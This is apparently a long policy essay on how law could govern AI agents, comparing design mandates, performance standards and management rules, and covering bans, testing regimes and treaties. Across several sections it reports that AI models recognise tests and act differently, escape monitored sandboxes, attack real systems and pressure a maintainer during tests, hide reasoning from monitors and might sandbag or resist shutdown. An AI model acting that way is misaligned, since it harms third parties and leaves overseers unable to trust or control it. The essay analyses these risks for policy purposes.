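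Bengio's appeals for regulation became more urgent that autumn, after several serious incidents involving agents. On 11 September he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that developers could correct this behaviour with "effective governance and a different training framework". A few days later he called for controls like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). By October he did not believe "we are on track to see sufficient government regulation in time", even though the companies were asking for it (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

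Governments have been quicker to fund LawZero than to regulate AI. LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will spend the money on a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

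The grants pay for development, which is one part of the alignment tax. They could make regulation easier to pass, since legislators are more likely to require a guardrail that already exists and that companies can afford. But the grants don't compensate a company for blocked actions, slower agents or lost customers, so they give it little reason to choose a strict threshold.

They also may not give LawZero enough time. Bengio told Goldman that the technical work could succeed in "a reasonable number of years", before misaligned systems become powerful enough to cause terrible problems. In October he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and that "we need to slow down". He is asking for a rule that slows AI development. Such a rule would give LawZero longer to finish a guardrail and catch up with the best agents, but companies could still leave the guardrail out.

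## Should the law prescribe the design or the result?

A law could require companies to install guardrails (a design mandate), or it could limit how much harm an agent may do and let companies choose the method (a performance standard). Legislators face the same choice over tools and bounded agents. A design mandate keeps a safer design in use even if a company thinks it has a better idea, while a performance standard does so only if riskier designs fail the tests.

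### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. A design mandate governs the work itself by requiring particular equipment or steps, and a performance standard governs the outcome. A management rule governs planning by requiring the company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

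For a factory that cooks chicken, a design mandate might require a certain kind of oven, and a performance standard might cap the number of bacteria in a sample. The US Department of Agriculture chose a management rule in 1996, because inspectors could not reliably detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. Under that rule, each meat or poultry plant must chart its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and decide what to do when a reading exceeds it. Inspectors can review the plan and the records, but the plant chooses its own limits.

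Each kind of rule requires different knowledge. To write a good design mandate, a regulator must know which method works, and what it costs, in every company the mandate covers. A performance standard requires a reliable way to measure the result. A management rule requires a regulator who can recognise a good plan and notice when a company isn't following it.

Design mandates are usually the worst for innovation. Coglianese and Lazer note that a company that has bought the required pollution filter may rely on it and never look for a process that uses fewer toxic chemicals. Performance standards leave room for a cheaper method, and The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts that since the early 1990s a presidential order has directed US agencies to prefer them where feasible. But a design mandate is easier to plan for. The Mercatus Center, a free-market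 research group, acknowledges that a company that installs the required design can be confident it is complying, but may be unsure under a performance standard.

Companies also evade each type of rule differently. Under a design mandate, a company can install the required part and then defeat its purpose. Under a performance standard, it can comply only during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls while the test was running. Under a management rule, a company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that allowed this. It required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plan.

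According to Coglianese and Lazer, performance standards are practical when results are easy to measure, and design mandates are practical when companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable. The case for a management rule is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI as a whole seems to meet neither condition. Its methods change from month to month, and nobody can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system by waiting to see how often it happens.

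The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has so far avoided prescribing designs. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing its risks. AISI wants to work with AI companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles what a management rule might require. It gives the company's reasons for believing its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and lists limitations, such as the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A regulator who received such a report would have to judge a long technical argument written by the company seeking approval.

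Particular actions by AI systems can be much more uniform than AI in general. A bank transfer works the same way whichever model requests it, so a design mandate for payments could be sensible even if one for AI as a whole would not be.

### One requirement, written two ways

Suppose legislators want to ensure that no agent spends money without human approval. They could write either of these rules.

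| | Design mandate | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The system must be unable to release a payment until a person has seen the payee and amount and approved it | At most one in 10,000 of the system's payments may be one that its owner did not authorise |
| What the regulator must know | Every route by which an agent can spend | How to recognise an unauthorised payment, and what rate is tolerable |
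| How to inspect it | Try to make the system pay without approval | Run tens of thousands of trial purchases |
| Main cost | Human time on every payment | Testing each new version |
| Easy way round it | One approval for a large prepaid balance | A test made up of simple purchases |

The performance standard requires that the owner wanted the payment, not that anyone approved it, so an agent that reliably follows general instructions could comply without ever stopping to ask a person.

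The performance standard is much cheaper for a business with many small bills. Suppose it makes 1,000 payments a month, averaging $200, and approving each one takes a minute of an employee's time at $1 a minute. The design mandate would cost $1,000 a month. Under the performance standard, an agent that only just complied would make one unauthorised payment every ten months, for an average loss of $20 a month.

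The developer would also have to pay for tests. If an agent's error rate is *r*, its chance of making *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*r*. So to be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the developer needs roughly 30,000 trial payments without an error. At 10 cents each, the trials would cost $3,000 per version of the agent, which the developer could spread over all its customers.

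A standard that averages across payments gives a mistaken $5 charge the same weight as a mistaken $5 million transfer. The regulator could weight mistakes by the amount of money instead, but the tests would then have to include enough large transfers to show how the agent handles them.

It also matters who has to prove compliance, which is one of several ways performance standards differ (Coglianese, 2017, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*). If developers must prove their error rate before they sell an agent, they have to run the 30,000 trials. If the regulator must prove a breach afterwards, it will depend on complaints, and many people never notice a wrong $5 charge.

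The design mandate is easier to inspect because the inspector doesn't need to know what the agent would choose to do. The bank can hold the money behind a lock that the agent has no way to open, and the inspector can test the lock. This only works if the lock is strong. In an AISI experiment described in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that stronger locks help.

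People could get around the mandate even if the lock held. An owner could approve a $10,000 balance on a shopping site and let the agent spend it freely, or the agent could sign up for a free trial that starts charging next month. Legislators could treat both as payments, but each correction makes the law longer, and companies will look for the next gap. The performance standard covers both cases without amendment, since an unwanted subscription is an unauthorised payment however the agent bought it. But companies and customers would argue over what the customer authorised. If someone asks an agent to book "somewhere nice" and it picks a hotel at $900 a night, it is hard to say whether it made an error.

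A management rule would require the developer to work out how its agent might misspend money, set limits, keep logs and investigate mistakes. These controls could adapt to new payment methods faster than the law could. But a developer could set a limit of $50,000 per payment and follow its own plan perfectly while protecting almost nobody.

Legislators could also combine the two rules. If the mandate covered only payments above $500 or to new payees, and 50 of the business's 1,000 payments qualified, approvals would cost $50 a month. The performance standard would apply to the other 950, where mistakes are smaller.

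### The case for forbidding some agents

People can count unauthorised payments and often reverse them. The strongest argument for design mandates concerns agents whose harms can be neither counted nor reversed. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Cohen and Kolt wrote it with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

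A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the danger in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. Many such agents learn by trial and error from a reward signal. A very advanced one would be good at getting reward, and the surest way to keep getting it is to remove anyone who could withhold it. Cohen allows that some of these agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody has a solid understanding of how to build one like that.

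Whether the law prescribes the design or the result would matter less if tests could identify dangerous agents. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, a tester has to give it a real or fake opportunity to escape. The agent might take a real opportunity, or it might recognize a fake one and behave well to get released. *Science*'s press summary, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), says the authors expect tests of a sufficiently capable agent to be "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen adds that a trick to make a fake opportunity look real might work for years, and appear in hundreds of research papers, before it fails on the first agent able to see through it.

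If he is right, a performance standard for these agents is impossible, because no test measures the result that matters. A regulator can still find out how developers train a system and how much computation they use, so it could enforce a rule on design, at least in principle. Cohen and colleagues would support the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen suggests that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate the resources needed to produce them, and forbid training that uses more than that.

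Cohen concedes that such a rule would stop some safe and useful systems, and says better research is the only way to reduce that loss. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Some agents would presumably remain legal because they don't plan far enough ahead. Cohen has proposed one, a bounded AI that works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only reward it can earn before the door opens. He admits that the delay would make it inconvenient for some businesses.

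The ban would last until people could verify that an advanced agent was safe. But it would make safety harder to verify, because researchers could not study the most capable agents. They would have to rely on theory and on weaker agents, which may behave differently.

### Models that suspect a test

The *Science* article did not treat any existing system as dangerous enough to threaten human survival, and the testing problem was largely theoretical at the time. Evidence from 2026 supports both parts of the article's warning, though not equally well.

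Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But a model that considers this possibility may not be sure of it, and it might do so just as often during ordinary work.

The main question for a performance standard is whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic looked for this effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from the company's safety report on the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,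 2026) points out that the report gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Suppose an agent tested against the spending standard behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. It suspects 96% of tests and never suspects one in real use. Only 4% of the trial payments would show how it behaves in real use, so the developer would need 750,000 of them instead of 30,000. At 10 cents each, these would cost $75,000, which a large company could easily afford. But if the agent recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough.

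Tests have also proved somewhat dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. In October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

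Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

These accidents complicate the usual worry that models behave better in tests than elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July exercise in a simulation and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. Believing it was in a test may therefore have made it behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

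Failing a test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing one. A regulator can reasonably block an agent that attacks strangers during an exercise, whether or not the agent believed the exercise was real. But if the next agent passes, it may be safer or just better at recognising exercises.

Watching agents after release could make up for some of this, but that is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, a monitor learns less from reading a model's reasoning when the model can work out more without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

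None of these models could take over the world's infrastructure, and the testers corrected their mistakes. The evidence shows that Cohen's problem exists at present levels of ability, but not that tests have become useless for ordinary risks such as a mistaken payment.

### Amodei's model of aviation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to test the result. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable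 risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

Amodei's main argument against a detailed list of requirements comes from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that a fixed list is likely to put 95% of the compliance effort into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a statute would be much harder to change. Anthropic has a stake in the question, since it would have to follow the rules and could afford tests that a smaller rival might not. But researchers who study regulation also argue that design mandates work badly when technology changes quickly.

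The proposal would also improve on voluntary testing, which companies can stop whenever they like. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both might stop giving AISI new models to test. AISI has since published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it did not lose access altogether, but it still needs the companies' consent.

Amodei's tests would favour tools and bounded agents only indirectly, because it should be easier to show that people will keep control of a system that can't act without them. An unrestricted agent that passed could still be sold alongside these safer designs and would probably outsell them. Their advantage also depends on how strict the loss-of-control test is, and passing a test is least convincing for this risk, because an AI system may behave better when it is being tested.

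The power to block applies to deployment, too. A company that failed the test could keep using the agent in its own laboratories unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

Amodei accepts that testing may not be enough for long. He would support more aggressive rules if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and in later essays he has called for limits on pace. He thinks it is too early to write rules for dangers whose form isn't yet clear, whereas Cohen thinks that waiting for a clear demonstration could mean acting too late.

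### What counts as an agent

Any rule that singles out agents has to define them, and Cohen's definition is hard to apply. It covers algorithms "designed to" prefer plans that serve a long-term goal. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further with rewards. Cohen called the result "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid" of an imitator and a reward-seeker, and in 2024 thought these models were strong because of the imitation. A developer could use that description to claim the exemption for imitators. Cohen also agreed that someone might retrain an imitator to pursue a goal and bring out abilities it had never shown, so the exemption could be a loophole.

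A limit on training computation can also miss abilities that come from software outside the model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents in which a separate controller breaks a job into smaller tasks, has a language model solve each one and searches for the best sequence of actions. Much of such an agent's skill comes from computation it uses while running. Two companies could buy the same model, and one could use it to draft letters while the other connected it to a controller and a bank account.

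A law that forbids agents but allows tools might not keep agents weak. The EA Forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* points out that an agent that plans badly could ask a non-agentic model for a plan and a forecast. An illegal agent built on legal tools would become more dangerous as those tools improved.

This suggests that the law should define a running system by what it can do without a person, and should place the duty on whoever connects it to the outside world. Under the payment mandate, for example, the bank won't release the money without approval, whether the software counts as an agent, a Scientist AI in a loop or an old-fashioned script. But the rule would need an exception for the automatic bill payments that banks already allow, and agents might find a way to use that exception.

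Osogami proposes a more general measure, the number of actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions once they knew that sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. Nobody would have to measure the agent's effects on the world, which helps when those effects are hard to observe.

The burden of limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person checks its work would depend on how quickly regulators raised the limit. If they started at 60 actions and allowed one more each week, agents would reach 1,000 after 18 years. If each review raised the limit by 10%, it would take 30 reviews. Companies could also split a long job among several agents that each stayed within the limit, or pay someone to press "continue", so the law would have to apply the limit to the combined actions of connected agents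 and specify what the person must check. Even then, the limit would treat all actions alike, although sending one email may do far more harm than reading 1,000 web pages.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general design mandate for human control. It applies to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job or loan applicants. Developers must build systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, override its output and stop it.

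A requirement that someone be able to intervene leaves a lot of freedom over the design. Nobody has to approve each action, so an agent can comply. But a stop button is a weak protection against a fast system. An agent that sent ten rejection letters a second would send 600 if someone took a minute to stop it.

The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This approval rule is bearable because matches that lead to action are fairly rare and a false one can get the wrong person arrested.

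The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. A broadly worded design mandate can therefore take years to become usable, and there is little experience so far of how regulators will enforce this one. The mandate also generally leaves out agents that shop or book trips for consumers, because those uses aren't on the high-risk list.

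### The Sanders–Casar definitions

Sanders and Casar's bill, which has not become law, would ban systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. In November 2026, Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use.

The objection is plausible on the wording of the summary, which doesn't say which humans to compare a model with or how many tasks count as a broad range. As with Aguirre's test for a weak system, each side could choose the comparison that suited it. A prosecutor could compare Claude Fable 5.2 with an average adult, and its developer could compare it with the best expert in each field. The phrase about easy modification extends the ban, because adding a controller or extra training can raise a model's performance a lot.

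*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the ban differently. It says the ban covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it, and any system with a dangerous ability such as subverting a shutdown command. In the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which implies that the rest of the system could remain. The difference matters a great deal to a developer whose model has once resisted shutdown in a test.

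Vague wording is especially harmful when a violation can lead to 20 years in prison. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Even if the courts upheld the law, cautious developers would do far less than it allows, and might abandon useful tools that regulators would have permitted. Prison, unlike damages, can deter the directors of a company that couldn't pay for a disaster, but the threat would work better with a measurable trigger, such as a named set of tests and a score. Developers would then know the limit, though they could try to score just below it.

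### Prescribing in Utah

A small experiment in Utah combines limits on design with evidence about results. On 5 October 2026, the state let Nolla Health's AI system start issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

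The system is a bounded AI, and the drug list is a design mandate. The list is easy to enforce because a pharmacy can refuse any drug that isn't on it. It also limits how much harm a mistake can do, even before anyone has measured how often mistakes happen.

The stages then work somewhat like a performance standard. By the same arithmetic as for the trial payments, if 100 patients were treated without a serious error, we could be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, we could be equally confident that it is below 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for an acne cream, but it would be far too little for a blood thinner, where one serious error in 200 patients could be fatal. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a doctor has already chosen the drug in those cases.

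The cost of supervision per patient falls as the pilot grows. If a physician spent three minutes on each of the first 500 patients, the reviews would take 25 hours, which a company could recover quickly if thousands of patients followed. Permanently requiring a physician to approve every prescription would remove much of the system's advantage. But the pilot works because errors are mostly visible and the treatments are mild. A staged release would be much less reassuring for an agent that might behave well for 500 cases because it detected that someone was checking.

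### Matching the rule to the design

For tool AI, a design mandate makes most sense when it covers a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as making large payments, deleting records or publishing software. The list can stay fairly stable while models change, inspectors can test whether a system blocks those actions until a person approves them, and people don't waste time approving harmless steps. Aguirre's safe harbours would reward companies for building tools, but they require an auditor to decide whether a whole system is passive, which a rule about particular actions does not.

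Bounded AI suits a mixture like Utah's. The law can set the permitted actions and a maximum loss, and regulators can relax these limits as results come in. This gives companies a reason to improve a bounded agent, which a fixed mandate doesn't. It also gives them a reason to hide errors, so someone other than the company has to collect the results.

A law requiring the Scientist AI design would be premature, because the design is unfinished and the law could tie companies to an early version. A performance standard for guardrails is more practical, because a regulator can test guardrails without requiring a particular technology. Testing can't show that the predictor inside a guardrail has no goals of its own, but a management rule could require developers to document its training and let outsiders inspect it.

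Amodei's tests are a sensible minimum for unrestricted agents, since they can at least stop an agent that fails. But they are a poor basis for approving agents that might be able to escape control, and for those agents the evidence better supports the ban that Cohen and colleagues propose. The ban applies only above some level of capability, however, and computation is a crude guide to that level. A regulator who wanted a better guide would have to test the agents, and some of them might deliberately perform below their ability.

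## Can the rules be enforced across borders?

A national rule binds people and companies within one country's jurisdiction, but anyone with enough chips can build an agent anywhere. If a country forbids companies to train or sell unrestricted agents, a developer could move its training to a data centre abroad. Foreign companies not subject to the rule could keep improving their agents and selling them in other countries.

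Someone could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and run the model in a loop as an agent.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one of the strictest AI treaties so far, and even they don't think governments could stop people from using models that are already public. Their treaty would only try to stop people from retraining those models on a large scale.

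How well a rule works across borders depends on what it regulates. A country's ban on training agents doesn't apply abroad. But a law that makes banks hold large payments until a person approves them also covers foreign agents that try to spend from accounts at those banks. A country can therefore protect its residents from many bad purchases without help from other countries. It can't protect its hospitals in this way from an agent that hacks them from abroad, because attackers look for routes that no such safeguard covers.

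### What AI chips could reveal

Most proposals for international enforcement start with computation, because chips are physical objects that governments can track and inspect. Four kinds of check come up often.

A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. With several servers, the regulator could check that a chip exported to one country hasn't ended up on another continent. The method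 fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on a different device, and a regulator can't use it to find out what the chip is computing.

With **allow-lists**, each chip stores a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in constant contact, so a chip that can connect to only 15 others can't take part. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An allow-list can therefore stop a small group from training a powerful agent. The group could still run a stolen one, because those 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold the one-terabyte model on the portable drive.

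Under a **metered licence**, a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until the regulator sends a new key. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. The regulator can add up how much computation each owner uses and withhold keys from owners who stop cooperating. But the meter doesn't show what the computation is for, so the regulator can't use it to distinguish an agent that is emptying a bank account from a program that is looking for tumours.

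In attested training, the developer keeps a cryptographic record that ties a finished model to the code, data and computation that produced it. An inspector reruns randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, 60 reruns would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment.

Attested training is the most useful of the four for a rule on design, because the code shows what the training rewarded. An inspector could confirm, for example, that training never rewarded a Scientist AI for the effects of its answers. But the record covers only training, so it can't show whether someone later put the model in a loop.

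These checks are not ready to use against a government that wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner could decline to install the necessary software on existing chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand skilled state attackers who feared being caught. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

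They would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, which requires finding the chips first. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

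### Why an agent looks like a tool

Inspectors who have found the chips can tell fairly well whether their owner is training a model or running one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running did, so an inspector could insist on cables that were fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. It is much harder to tell a tool from an agent, because both are trained models in use, and the chips do the same arithmetic whether a person decides what to do with the output or a program acts on it.

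The difference between an AI tool and an agent lies in the model's permissions and the software around it, and an operator can change both in minutes. To check them, an inspector would need to read each service's code and logs, which may contain customers' private data or military secrets. Patterns of use are an ambiguous clue, because chips that are busy all night may be running agents while their users sleep or serving millions of tool users in many time zones.

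Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI system than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they weren't very worried about this, because the models of the time didn't obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. Their reasoning is less reassuring now that agents can run engineering projects for days.

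An international rule on design would be easiest to enforce at places that governments already supervise. For example, a treaty could require banks in every member country to hold any large payment initiated by software until a person approves it. Inspectors could then test the banks instead of inspecting data centres. The rule would cover only a few kinds of action, but it would at least regulate the system's design rather than its size.

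### What the international plans would ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty is mainly a capability rule. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposes, and retraining older models with more than 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility.

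The draft also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips, because without this the limits on computation would soon fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need 243 times less in five years, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the level that requires any permission, and 16 H100s could train the model in three days.

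The draft treaty would do little to protect safer designs. Owners could keep running existing models, including agents, under supervision, but LawZero couldn't train a large new Scientist AI without an exemption. Its technical body could grant an exemption for work it considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto it.

The United States and China would initially make up the whole Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before ordering an inspection of a suspicious site. The country under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. As drafted, each country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

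A country that broke the treaty could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Members would agree in advance not to treat this as an act of aggression. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between the two nuclear powers where most of the leading developers are based.

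*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, comes closer to a rule on design. Besides superintelligence, it would forbid systems that can break out of their environment, systems that improve other AI systems, and "unbounded" systems, whose capabilities developers can't establish in advance. National regulators would enforce these limits through licences, and a treaty would extend them to other countries. A ban on unbounded systems would directly favour bounded AI. But a foreign inspector couldn't check compliance by counting computing operations, and would have to judge the developer's evidence about each system.

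Aguirre would start with national law and work towards agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments could enforce the compute caps abroad by controlling the supply of chips. The strict liability and safe harbours that favour tools would be less effective there, because a court can do little to a foreign developer with no assets or customers in its country.

All three plans are therefore better at limiting computation than at influencing design. A country that signed one of them might have good reason to believe that its rivals weren't training enormous models, but not that they were keeping people in charge of the models they had.

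### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Any of these plans would need the United States and China, whose governments have so far agreed only to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

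On the day the agreement was announced, President Trump ruled out going much further. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He opposed working with China on the technology because the United States was ahead, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

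The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's phrase sounds closer to a rule on design than anything Trump has offered. But it required no concession from him, and we can't infer from it whether China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

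An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it can't show either government what the other is building. The draft treaty would let Chinese inspectors refuse an American company permission to train a model. Nothing Trump said that autumn suggests he would consider this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and propose building up to a treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The dialogue could be a first stage if the two sides used it to exchange information that each could check.

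### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have more experience negotiating over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control. These talks are unusually relevant because they concern how much a machine may do without a person, rather than how intelligent it is or how fast the technology advances.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva on AI weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making the rules binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

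*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any single country, including those that stood to give up the most, could block an agreement, and the result was weak.

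A 1995 protocol to the convention forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so consensus rules don't make it impossible to ban a weapon's design. That ban was probably easier to agree on because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas many now see autonomous drones as essential.

General-purpose agents look more like the drones, since they are useful to almost every industry as well as to armies. A treaty requiring human approval for all their actions would probably meet the same resistance. Governments might accept a treaty that covered only a few actions they don't want anyone's agents to take, such as launching nuclear weapons, because each would give up little by signing. Even that treaty could take years, and the Geneva talks have shown that a majority of countries can't force the leading powers to join.

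### Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The most common objection to a national rule is that it would slow the country that adopts it and let a less careful rival overtake. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in statements from the US government, OpenAI and Google. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that winning the race without safeguards makes a country safer.

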